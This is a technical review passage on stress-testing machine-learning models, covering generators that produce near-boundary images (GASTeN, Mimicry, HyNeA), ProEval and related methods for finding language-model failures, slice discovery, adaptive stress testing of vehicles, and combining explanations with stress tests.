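Bayes-TrEx keeps the generator fixed and searches among its codes. *GASTeN* (Cunha, Soares and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the generator so that most codes produce pictures near the boundary of one particular classifier. After training, making another such picture takes only one pass through the generator.

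GASTeN is a type of GAN. A GAN consists of a generator *G* and a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. The generator's loss, *L*_GAN, is low when its pictures fool the discriminator. GASTeN trains the two networks in the normal way for a few passes through the data. It then adds a penalty for pictures on which the classifier *C* is confident:

*L* = *L*_GAN + α × |*C*(*G*(*z*)) − 0.5|.

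*C*(*G*(*z*)) is the classifier's probability for one of its two classes, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If α is 20, an output of 90% adds 8 to the loss and an output of 55% adds 1. The generator lowers the total loss by making pictures that the discriminator rates as real and the classifier rates close to 50%.

Cunha and colleagues tested this on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The generated images were closer to the boundary than the originals but still realistic, and some also confused people. However, few models did well on both goals.

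Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, in *GASTeNv2* (2024), made two changes. First, they replaced one layer in each network with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across an image. This restored the design of an earlier GAN that GASTeN had modified. Second, they tried a new penalty based on a normal distribution centred on 0.5:

*L* = *L*_GAN + α × [½ ln σ² + (*C*(*G*(*z*)) − 0.5)² / (2σ²)].

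With a variance σ² of 0.01, the first term in the brackets is ½ ln 0.01 ≈ −2.30. For an output of 0.45, the second term is 0.0025/0.02 = 0.125, which gives a total of about −2.18. For an output of 0.9, the second term is 0.16/0.02 = 8, which gives a total of about 5.70.

The important difference between the penalties is how strongly they push the output toward 0.5. The old penalty pushes with the same force α at every distance from 0.5, while the new one pushes with a force of α × |output − 0.5| / σ², which is 5α at an output of 0.45 and 40α at 0.9. The new penalty therefore acts most strongly on the pictures the classifier is most confident about, and much less on those that are already nearly ambiguous.

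Teixeira and colleagues regard the adjustable variance as the main advantage of the new penalty, because it lets a tester choose how much confidence to tolerate. But in their experiments they fixed the variance during training, so ½ ln σ² was a constant with no effect on what the generator learned. Only the ratio α/σ² mattered, so halving the variance was the same as doubling α, and two of their six combinations of settings were equivalent. A variance of 0.01 also does not ensure that 68% of outputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6, as it would if the outputs were normally distributed, because the penalty is lowest when every output is exactly 0.5.

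Teixeira and colleagues later used the same loss for their AmbiGANs.

### Realism and closeness to the boundary

To compare the versions, Teixeira and colleagues used each one to generate 10,000 pictures of 5s and 3s, then counted the pictures to which the classifier assigned a probability between 40% and 60%. They did this for three small classifiers with one, two and four filters in their first layer and accuracies of 91.85%, 94.37% and 96.32%, respectively. The table gives the number of these near-boundary pictures, with the FID of all 10,000 in brackets.

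| Version | One filter | Two filters | Four filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GASTeN | 2,620 (5.8) | 2,021 (7.8) | 1,579 (11.8) |
| New layers, old penalty | 6,756 (20.5) | 4,777 (20.7) | 4,595 (24.7) |
| New layers, new penalty | 6,613 (26.6) | 5,482 (28.6) | 5,074 (32.8) |

For the four-filter classifier, changing the layers nearly tripled the number of near-boundary pictures, from 1,579 to 4,595, but worsened the FID from 11.8 to 24.7. Adding the new penalty then produced 10% more such pictures but raised the FID by another third. For the one-filter classifier, the penalty produced slightly fewer near-boundary pictures and a worse FID, so these results give little reason to prefer it.

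Part of this trade-off comes from how FID works. It compares whole sets of pictures, and few real digits are ambiguous. Booth and colleagues, using a different classifier, found 12 in 10,000. A generator that matched MNIST perfectly would produce ambiguous digits about as rarely, so one that produces thousands must get a worse FID even if every picture looks like real handwriting. The FID of 24.7 may therefore partly reflect an unusual mixture of digits rather than poorly drawn ones. Teixeira and colleagues looked at samples from both designs and judged them very similar in quality.

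They chose the new layers, but a tester who cares most about realism might choose differently. For the one-filter classifier, the original GASTeN's near-boundary pictures had an FID of 9.2, compared with 20.1 for the new layers. Generated pictures are cheap, so a tester could make 26,000 with the original version, throw away those far from the boundary, and keep about as many as the new version provides in 10,000. (FID needs at least 2,048 pictures, so there are no matching figures for the original GASTeN with the other two classifiers.)

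The new layers may also make training more reliable. Mode collapse, in which a generator makes nearly the same picture whatever code it receives, occurred in two of the 36 runs of the original version and in none of the 36 runs with the new layers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

In every row of the table, the more accurate classifiers had fewer near-boundary pictures. This fits the suggestion by Booth and colleagues that good classifiers are seldom unsure about realistic digits. It also means that near-boundary pictures are hardest to find for the models people are most likely to use.

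### Mixing two classes

Digits and small pictures of clothes were a sensible starting point because they are easy to generate and easy for people to judge. To test classifiers of photographs, researchers needed better generators and a more directed search. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that uses StyleGAN, a GAN whose codes have separate layers. In the paper's version, the first three layers mainly control overall shape and perspective, the next four control textures and finer structure, and the last ones control colour.

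Mimicry starts by generating a picture of a chosen class, such as a 5, and checks that the classifier recognises it. It then finds the class that the classifier considers second most likely, perhaps 6, and generates a code for that class too. Next, it mixes the two codes layer by layer:

mixed code = κ × (code for 5) + (1 − κ) × (code for 6),

with a separate κ for each layer. A mixture could, for example, take most of its shape from the 5 and most of its stroke texture from the 6.

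An evolutionary algorithm searches for good values of κ. It tries many sets of values, keeps and recombines the best, and repeats. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the classifier's probabilities for the two classes, the algorithm tries to minimise

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂).

Probabilities of 48% and 44% give about 0.04, while 90% and 5% give about 0.89. A second objective rewards sets of κ that differ from those already tried. The search needs only the classifier's probabilities, so Mimicry, unlike GASTeN, can test a model whose internals are secret.

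Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on five image datasets, from MNIST to ten animal classes from ImageNet, and allowed 15,000 predictions for each picture. Its pictures were closer to the boundary than those of two older tools on every dataset. On MNIST, however, the difference from one of them, Sinvad, which adds random noise to the codes of a VAE, was small enough to be chance. On ImageNet, 59% of Sinvad's pictures had drifted to a boundary that didn't involve the original class, compared with 7% of Mimicry's.

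About 20 people per collection then looked at ten of Mimicry's pictures and selected any classes they recognised. The last column below is the sum of the rates at which they recognised the original class and the class Mimicry mixed in.

| Collection | Seconds per 15,000 predictions | Recognised any class | Recognised an intended class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 77 | 94.4% | 69.7% |
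| House numbers | 78 | 86.5% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81 | 80.3% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet | 413 | 71.1% | 25.2% |

Mimicry's good results on digits cast some doubt on the idea that classifiers are hardly ever unsure about sharp digits. Its MNIST generator had an FID of 0.91, while the GAN that rarely worked for Booth and colleagues had 11.83. The classifiers were different, and FIDs from different studies aren't strictly comparable, but Booth and colleagues may have had trouble partly because their search was weaker.

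On ImageNet, Mimicry often produced pictures that left the classifier undecided between two animals, but people saw neither animal in them. Sinvad did slightly better on this measure, at 30.7%, apparently because it mostly blurs pictures and leaves the original animal visible. It was also much faster, at about 8 seconds per 15,000 predictions. A tester who uses Mimicry on photographs will have to discard many of the results.

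One way to get more usable pictures is to avoid unusual codes. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull each code *w* towards the average code *w̄* before Mimicry starts mixing:

new code = *w̄* + ψ × (*w* − *w̄*).

A ψ of 1 changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical pictures. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 pictures as valid with a ψ of 1 and 20 of 25 with a ψ of 0.6. The pictures also became more alike, with the average visual difference between them falling from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10, the same setting raised the number of valid pictures from 13 to 17.

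Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that pulls each code only as far as necessary. On MNIST, it kept the pictures more varied than any fixed setting did and needed 161 starting codes instead of 504. People accepted 15 of its 25 pictures. On CIFAR-10, it had no clear advantage over leaving the codes alone. With only 25 pictures per setting, the best value of ψ is hard to determine.

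### Steering diffusion models

The most realistic image generators are now often diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and create new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. A technique called guidance steers this process towards a requested class, which normally makes ambiguous pictures harder to generate. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports that the usual forms of guidance push pictures away from decision boundaries, where most low-quality pictures arise.

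*NatADiff* (2025) steers image generation towards the region where two classes meet. For 12 pairs of ImageNet classes, the generated images landed near the boundary between the two classes on a map built from ResNet-50's internal features. As the images approached the boundary, they included more of the visual context associated with the second class. The map isn't independent evidence that the images are ambiguous, because the same ResNet-50 guided their generation.

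HyNeA, which appeared in January 2026, uses a diffusion model to make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, leave the diffusion model itself unchanged and attach a trainable copy of some of its layers. For each test picture, the method goes through these steps:

1. Generate a picture from noise and check that the model under test recognises the object.
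2. Calculate a loss with two parts, one for the difference from the first picture and one for how far the model is from the chosen wrong answer.
3. Trace the loss back through the model under test and through every noise-removal step, and adjust the attached layers to reduce it.
4. Generate the picture again from the same noise, and stop once the model's answer has changed.

Unlike Mimicry, HyNeA has no 50% target. Because it stops soon after the model's answer changes, many of its pictures are probably near the boundary, but Weissl and colleagues don't report how near. HyNeA also needs access to the tested model's internals to calculate the adjustments, so it can't be used when only the model's answers are available.

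Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and with GIFTbench, which adds noise to a diffusion model's codes and recombines them. They gave Mimicry the same loss as HyNeA, so the comparison tested how well the methods cause wrong answers, not how well they find ties between classes. The ranges below cover three ImageNet classifiers.

| ImageNet result | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
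| Pictures that changed the model's answer | 100% | 82–95% | 100% |
| Answers outside the original top two classes | 0% | 12–52% | 75–84% |
| Predictions per picture | 17–25 | 2,485–2,529 | 282–700 |
| Seconds per picture | 64–98 | 109–121 | 190–213 |
| People still saw the original class | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Realism, rated by people from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

HyNeA needed about a hundredth as many predictions as Mimicry, but it was only somewhat faster, because computing the loss's derivatives through a diffusion model is slow. The researchers estimate that Mimicry would take about 1,150 seconds per picture with a diffusion model, so using derivatives saves a lot of time when the generator is large.

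The first row of the table overstates the number of errors because it counts every change from the model's original answer. In about a fifth of judgments, people no longer clearly saw the original class in HyNeA's pictures, so the new answer may have been correct. The ratings come from 20 people who agreed with one another only moderately, and each person saw just two pictures from GIFTbench, so the comparison with Mimicry is more reliable than the one with GIFTbench.

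HyNeA also worked on two other kinds of model. On a model that identifies attributes such as glasses or a smile in photographs of faces, it changed the chosen attribute every time, taking an average of 221 seconds per picture. GIFTbench succeeded 47% of the time and took 1,217 seconds. Mimicry took 52 seconds but succeeded only 1% of the time, because its generator had no classes to mix. The other model detects objects in street scenes. On average, HyNeA changed all five of its most confident detections, while GIFTbench changed 72% of them, mostly by degrading the whole picture.

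Producing realistic pictures with HyNeA can still be slow. Its main setting is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. Very small adjustments could take 20 minutes per picture, and large ones damaged the picture. As Weissl and colleagues varied the learning rate, FID closely tracked people's ratings of realism, with a rank correlation of 0.82. This supports using FID to tune one method on one kind of picture, but it doesn't solve the problem with comparing GASTeN's versions, whose generators were deliberately producing different proportions of ambiguous digits.

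Near-boundary pictures are easier to use when their correct label is known in advance. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) looks for generated pictures near the boundary of a detector that separates real photographs from AI-generated ones. These pictures are all AI-generated, however the detector classifies them, whereas a digit halfway between 5 and 3 may have no correct label. The paper therefore adds them to the detector's training data as fakes, alongside real photographs and ordinary generated pictures. It reports that this made the detector better at recognising pictures from generators that weren't in its training data, and that the first round of searching had already exposed the main gaps.

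## Searching for inputs on which a model fails

A tester who knows the correct answers can search directly for wrong ones, including those a model gives with high confidence. The main difficulty is the time and effort each test can take. A small image classifier can label hundreds of pictures a second, but a language model may need several seconds for one answer, which a person or another language model may then have to grade. Testers therefore try to predict failures before running the model under test, or use each failure to decide where to look next.

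### Predicting failures from other models' results

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from Google DeepMind that saves queries with a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts how the model under test will do on each question. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score on question *x*, with 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let *p*(*x*) be the data distribution. ProEval has two objectives. One is to estimate the average failure rate,

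*S* = ∫ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*,

and the other is to find members of the set of failures,

*X*_λ = {*x* : *f*(*x*) ≥ λ}.

The threshold λ matters for graded scores, such as the severity of an unsafe answer. For right and wrong answers, 0.5 will do.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process. It gives each question a predicted score μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It also gives each pair of questions a covariance *k*, which is positive if models tend to fail both or neither. Once the model under test has answered question *x*₁ with score *y*₁, the prediction for any other question *x* becomes

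μ(*x*) + [*k*(*x*, *x*₁) / (*k*(*x*₁, *x*₁) + noise)] × (*y*₁ − μ(*x*₁)).

If other models have already answered the questions, their results supply the starting values. Suppose two of four earlier models failed question 1, and one of those two also failed question 2. The predictions start at 0.5 and 0.25. The variance of the scores on question 1 is 1/3, and their covariance with the scores on question 2 is 1/6. If a new model fails question 1, its predicted score on question 2 rises, ignoring noise, to

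0.25 + (1/6 ÷ 1/3) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

If it gets question 1 right, the prediction falls to 0.

When no model has answered the questions before, ProEval uses text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It makes similar predictions for questions with similar embeddings. A tuned version first adjusts the embeddings to fit earlier test results.

### Choosing questions for an average or for failures

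To estimate the average, ProEval picks the question that most reduces the variance of *S*:

next question = the *x* that maximises V[*S* | results so far] − V[*S* | results so far and *x*].

A question reduces the variance a lot if its result is closely related to the results of many others. The reduction doesn't depend on whether the model gets the question right, so ProEval can choose a whole batch in advance. The questions it picks aren't a representative sample, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to run benchmarks more efficiently, warns that scores from such samples need correction. ProEval averages the surrogate's predictions over the whole benchmark instead of the scores on the questions it picked.

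To find failures, it picks the question with the highest value of

α(*x*) = 1[μ(*x*) + βσ(*x*) ≥ λ] × σ(*x*)².

The first factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so it removes questions that the model will probably get right. The second factor favours questions about which the surrogate is uncertain. With β = 0 and λ = 0.5, a question with a prediction of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.01, while one with 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.09. ProEval chooses the second question because it will reveal more about an unexplored area, although the first is more likely to produce a failure. A larger β also allows questions with lower predictions if those predictions are uncertain enough.

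Huang and colleagues first tested ProEval's estimates of the average failure rate. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions that need several unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Using about 16 of these questions, or 1%, ProEval estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate with an error of 1.1 percentage points. Random samples of the same size were off by 6.2 points on average. Across four benchmarks, other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions as ProEval to get within one point. ProEval sometimes needed only one or two, so nearly all of the estimate came from other models' results.

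Borrowing results from other models can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate for an unusual model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ProEval's estimate for Gemma 3 12B was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. As a safeguard, ProEval groups models with similar errors and makes no estimate if the tested model's group has fewer than three models. On three of nine benchmarks that had no results from other models, the version with untuned embeddings did worse than random sampling. Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on the estimate's error, but it is informative only if there are more earlier models than test questions. The experiments did not meet that condition, since they used 16 models and at least 700 questions per benchmark, but a developer who saves many versions of a model during training might.

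The search for failures succeeded more consistently. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 48% of the 100 questions that ProEval picked from StrategyQA, compared with 17.3% of randomly chosen questions. On GSM8K, the rates were 30% and 7%. Some of the picked questions may have wrong answers in the benchmark itself, so that nearly every model "fails" them, like the mislabelled pictures that Booth and colleagues found in test sets.

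### Writing new questions

A benchmark contains a limited number of hard questions, so ProEval can also have a language model write more. It gives the language model a few questions that the surrogate predicts the model under test will fail and asks for a new one with the same pattern of reasoning. The new questions tend to copy the subject as well as the reasoning, so problems about counting apples lead to more problems about counting apples.

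To prevent this, another version sorts the benchmark into topics and assigns the writer a topic. It chooses topics with Lakkaraju and colleagues' slot-machine rule, which balances topics that have produced many failures against rarely tried ones. The example questions can come from any topic, so a problem about shopping discounts could become one about rock climbing with the same steps.

Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to write the questions. These are the shares that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, using the untuned embeddings:

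| Source of questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, chosen at random | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Benchmark, chosen by ProEval | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New, without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New, modelled on random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New, modelled on ProEval's examples | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New, with ProEval's examples and topics | 26.0% | 31.3% |

The choice of examples mattered, since random examples were no better than none. On GSM8K, the instructions could explain part of the difference, because only the guided prompt told the writer to mimic the examples' reasoning. On StrategyQA, both prompts gave that instruction, and ProEval's examples still produced nearly twice as many failures.

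The weak result is the 26.0% in the last row. Unguided writing did better there, at 30.3%, although Huang and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat the random ones. The tuned version of the same method reached only 33.0%. The unguided questions were much more alike than the others, so a few patterns that the model happened to get wrong may have raised their failure rate. The high rate also seems specific to the model that wrote these questions. When five other models wrote them, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed between 6.5% and 15.1% of the unguided questions, and every guided method had a higher failure rate.

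Failures were harder to find in stronger models, but guidance still helped. GPT-5 failed 18.9% of the StrategyQA-style questions that the tuned version wrote for chosen topics, compared with 5.1% of unguided questions. On mathematics problems, the best guided method reached a failure rate of 20.5%, compared with 3.2% without guidance.

### When the question writer is wrong

The model that writes a question also supplies the answer used for scoring, which can be wrong. To measure how often this happens, four of the study's authors independently solved 80 randomly chosen questions. Huang and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro's answer was right on 72 of them. On five of the other eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, so the automatic scoring missed a failure. On two, it gave a different wrong answer, which the scoring correctly counted as a failure. On the last, it gave the right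 answer, though with flawed reasoning, which the scoring also counted as a failure.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the reported failure rates are a lower bound, because a weaker model will usually fail wherever the stronger question writer does. That is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the last of the eight questions is an exception. It is much less convincing for GPT-5, which may well be right where Gemini 3 Pro is wrong. If a tenth of Gemini 3 Pro's answers are wrong and GPT-5 gets all of those questions right, they account for 10 of the 18.9 percentage points in GPT-5's reported failure rate.

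Some of the published failures are also invalid inputs. In one, Sarah answers 15 trivia questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would require 3.75 wrong answers. In another, Peter is 40, and the two clues to Quinton's age contradict each other, giving 25½ and 13⅓.

Huang and colleagues argue that the differences between the methods are still meaningful because all the methods used the same question writer. This assumes that guided and unguided questions are equally likely to be flawed, and the check gives no separate figures for the two. Guided questions tend to have more conditions, which leaves more room for contradictions.

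### Building tests around gaps in knowledge and reasoning

Other systems start from the model's own errors. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search Wikipedia for subjects that a language model knows poorly. Their method, SEA, works as follows:

1. Pick 40 random paragraphs and have GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about each, with several rewordings so that one awkward phrase doesn't decide the result.
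2. Keep the paragraphs on which the model under test gets more than half of the questions wrong.
3. Find articles similar to those paragraphs, then similar paragraphs within the articles, and test 40 of them.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, dropping any paragraph whose successors have an average error rate below 50%.

The collection has 28.8 million paragraphs, so testing a model on all of them would be impractical. Song and colleagues compared SEA with AutoBencher, which builds hard benchmarks from chosen Wikipedia topics. Eight models got an average of 38% of SEA's questions wrong and 30% of AutoBencher's. The largest gap they highlight was for DeepSeek-V3, which got 42% wrong with SEA and 26% with AutoBencher.

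They also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as a third method, Automated Capability Discovery, but this counts paragraphs for SEA and whole tasks for the other method. Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found every answer present and correct in the paragraph it came from. This makes wrong answers much less of a concern than in ProEval, where the writer has no text to rely on. Because the students had the paragraphs to refer to, their check doesn't show whether each question makes sense without its paragraph.

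Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, try to describe a weakness in reasoning before testing it. They gave Llama-3.3-70B each problem in the standard benchmark MATH five times and collected the problems it always got wrong. A second language model proposed hypotheses about the skills involved, and a program scored each hypothesis by how well it matched Llama's right and wrong answers. Llama then wrote new problems to fit the best hypotheses. Three stronger models and a manual check supplied the correct answers.

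Llama solved 77% of MATH but only 45% of the problems written to test the hypothesis that it struggles with modular arithmetic, divisibility and the properties of integers. For six of the ten hypotheses, it solved at least 90% of the problems, so most of the supposed weaknesses produced problems that were easier than the original benchmark. Each hypothesis had only 20 problems. If Llama's true success rate were 77%, it would solve nine or fewer out of 20 about one time in 500, so the weakness in modular arithmetic is probably real, even allowing for the choice of the worst of ten sets.

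Fu and colleagues point out that the label given to a weakness may still be wrong. A model could fail problems about modular arithmetic because of their wording, their length or another skill they require. Fu and colleagues also noticed that Llama wrote more flawed problems when the hypothesis about its weakness was more accurate, since it was then writing about what it understood least. They removed the flawed problems they found. If the same thing happens in ProEval, guided questions will contain more errors than unguided ones, and those errors will cause part of the difference in failure rates.

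Developers can use the results of such a search in training. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a small model for pictures and text, trained with the help of a stronger "teacher" model. The developers first collect the items in their labelled training pool that the small model gets wrong. The teacher then searches for further failures and, after each round, groups the new ones and adds them to a catalogue that starts with weaknesses the developers already know about. Each entry has a severity score and the questions that bring out the weakness.

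### Grouping failures into slices

A list of failures is easier to act on if someone can tell what the failures have in common. Slice discovery algorithms search a labelled data set for groups of similar inputs on which the model often fails, without anyone specifying which features to look for. They usually embed each input and then cluster the embeddings.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) outlines several ways to search for inputs on which a model fails. GEORGE reduces the model's own embeddings to two dimensions and clusters the inputs within each class. Spotlight looks for dense regions of the embedding space with high loss. Domino uses embeddings from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, and groups pictures that are similar in both content and error. Because CLIP represents pictures and text in the same space, Domino can also retrieve a phrase that describes each group.

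*CB-SLICE* argues that a description from a separate model may have little to do with why the tested model failed. It instead searches the tested model's internal concepts. This requires a model designed to base its answers on concepts that people can name, so the method doesn't apply to ordinary networks.

All these methods can find only failures already present in a data set. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which tests models that generate pictures from text, writes new prompts as needed, so it can isolate the smallest set of attributes that causes a failure. However, there are far too many possible prompts to try them all, and each picture takes time to generate.

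### Whether people can use the groups

Someone has to look at a group of pictures to diagnose the failure, deciding, for example, that a car's camera system misses stop signs in snow. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people get this right.

The researchers trained an image model to recognise everyday objects and ran Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, on photographs of five kinds of object, such as trains and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 pictures and described where they thought the model did badly. Some groups were random errors, but the students didn't know which. The researchers then found other pictures that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that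 object overall.

| | Domino | PlaneSpot | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 73% | 49% | 35% |
| Pictures that matched the description, out of 20 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 8.8 |

The only statistically significant difference was that Domino led to correct descriptions more often than random errors did. The researchers could check only 136 of the 180 descriptions because they didn't find enough matching pictures for the rest.

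Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60% of descriptions were correct, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for errors and can leave out similar pictures that the model got right. Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. In 200 snowy photographs of stop signs, it will miss about 60. An algorithm could group 20 of those misses, and people who saw only that group would wrongly conclude that snow caused the errors.

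The students also disagreed with one another. Three people saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups. One group they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions.

Before acting on a description, a developer should therefore test the model on a fuller set of inputs that match it. SemSlicer, the tool presented in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), finds all the examples in a data set that fit a given description, whether or not the model got them wrong. For object detection, *GH-ESD* (2025) proposes possible causes of failure and then tests them statistically.

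Evaluations of these tools don't always measure whether the diagnosis is right. The user study in *HiBug2* (2025), for example, asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred for coherence, coverage, insight and ease of use. Given Johnson and colleagues' results, a preference for coherent groups is poor evidence that a tool helps people find real weaknesses.

### Teaching users where a language model fails

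Users of a language model could also benefit from knowing its weak points. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, set out to explain an earlier experiment in which such lessons did not improve people's accuracy on exam questions. They measure whether a pattern is worth teaching with two numbers:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

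error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group.

In the earlier example with 10,000 digits, the classifier made 40 mistakes on 100 crossed 7s and about 158 on everything else. Crossed 7s have a coverage of 20% and an error ratio of 40/60, or 0.67. The group "all digits" would have a coverage of 100% but an error ratio of only 0.02, so a warning about it would be useless.

Stringham and colleagues looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5 among 4,900 school mathematics problems, labelled by the skill they require. GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors, while the more capable GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. As models improve, fewer of their errors may fall into groups that are simple enough to teach.

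Automatic methods recovered these known groups with mixed success. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better than clustering embeddings. The method from the earlier experiment did poorly.

In a user study, lessons about failure patterns helped people predict when the language model would be wrong, but didn't make people and model together more accurate. A person can know that the model is unreliable on a problem and still be unable to solve it, so the lessons are more likely to help someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

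### Failures that build up over time

An aircraft or a car can fail because of a series of small events, none of which would be dangerous alone. If each of 50 time steps has ten possible events, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences, far too many to try. Adaptive stress testing (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) trains a search agent to find sequences that lead to failure in a simulator.

At each step of the simulation, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a move by another vehicle, and the system under test reacts. The agent earns a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances that led to it were likely. Over many simulations, the agent learns which disturbances earn high rewards.

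Likelihood matters because almost any vehicle can be made to crash. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the vehicle's lane at the last moment, and no driving software could prevent that collision. The method therefore looks for the most probable way a failure could happen, like a bank's reverse stress test. This requires a good model of how likely each disturbance is.

The original search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which was already well known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree of possible choices and spends most of its time on promising branches, but keeps trying those it has explored less. The agent doesn't need access to the simulator's internals. Lee and colleagues also developed a version in which the agent controls only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step.

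They used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. The agent looked for near collisions in simulated encounters between two or three aircraft, and the researchers reported what it found to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the agent for sequences in which only the new system failed. A developer can use the same comparison to check whether an update has introduced new faults.

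*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies the method to a simulated self-driving car. It reports that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

Even when the agent is rewarded for finding likely failures, it can find ones that are of little use to developers. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reported that the agent tended to find collisions the car couldn't have avoided and to repeat the same types of failure. Building knowledge about driving into the search produced a larger and more varied set of failures.

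## What explanation methods and stress tests each supply

After a search for failures, the tester still has to work out why the model failed. People often get this wrong, as Johnson and colleagues found when they asked students to diagnose groups of misclassified photographs. Explanation methods are meant to help with this. The argument that explanations and stress tests complement each other has four premises:

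1. A local explanation describes a model's answer to one input, so somebody must choose the input.
2. What people learn from the explanation depends on which input they choose.
3. The test set of an accurate model contains few of its weak points.
4. A stress test finds weak points but doesn't reveal why the model fails on them.

If all four claims are true, stress tests supply inputs worth explaining, and explanations supply reasons for the failures. Booth and colleagues designed Bayes-TrEx partly with this in mind. The claim about stress tests is the weakest, because a well-chosen change to an input can reveal the cause of a failure without a separate explanation method.

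### A cylinder mistaken for a sphere

Bayes-TrEx samples likely inputs that a classifier labels with a chosen confidence. It found a computer-drawn scene of cylinders and cubes that the classifier was 97.1% sure contained one sphere. Booth and colleagues then applied SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over several noisy copies of a picture, and the map highlighted a small red cylinder. When they redrew the scene without that cylinder, the classifier's probability of a sphere fell to 0.1%.

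The redrawing is stronger evidence than the saliency map because it measures what happens when the object is gone, while the map only estimates the effect of tiny changes to pixels. These scenes have at most ten objects, so deleting each one in turn would also have identified the cylinder, and the map saved just a few redrawings. It would save more work on a photograph, where there is no list of objects to delete.

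In another scene with no cubes, the classifier predicted a cube with high confidence. The map highlighted a shiny red cylinder at the front, but removing it lowered the predicted probability of a cube only to 29.0%. The cylinder was therefore the main cause but probably not the only one, which the map alone would not have shown.

Neither test shows why the cylinders looked like other shapes. The cause could have been their colour, size, shine or position. Because a computer draws the scenes, a tester could find out by changing one property at a time, which would be another stress test.

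### Explaining typical ambiguous digits

Gomes and colleagues combine the two approaches more systematically. Their method has four steps:

1. Train GASTeN, a generator that aims for a classifier's decision boundary, and make 15,000 pictures. Keep those for which the classifier's output is within 10 percentage points of 50%.
2. Record the activity of the classifier's second-to-last layer for each picture, compress these numbers, and sort the pictures into between 3 and 15 clusters.
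3. From each cluster, pick the picture with the smallest total distance to the others.
4. Use GradientSHAP, a version of SHAP based on derivatives, to estimate how much each pixel contributed to the output.

The researchers applied the method to 15 combinations of task and classifier, and present the explanations for one that separates 7s from 1s. All the typical pictures lack part of the 7's top. In the maps, pixels at the 7's upper corner and along its middle line count towards "7", while pixels in the picture's centre tend to count towards "1". They conclude that the classifier has difficulty learning the top of the 7.

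That conclusion is plausible but untested. People can see the missing stroke without a map, and a 7 without its top looks like a 1 to them too. Painting the stroke back in and seeing whether the output rises would be a simple check. Gomes and colleagues leave quantitative validation to future work.

The maps also depend on the choice of reference pictures. GradientSHAP compares a picture with these references, and each pixel's share is proportional to the difference between its value and the reference value. If the reference is entirely black, a black pixel always gets a share of zero, so the map can't show that a white stroke is missing. To show this, the reference pictures need white pixels where the stroke would be.

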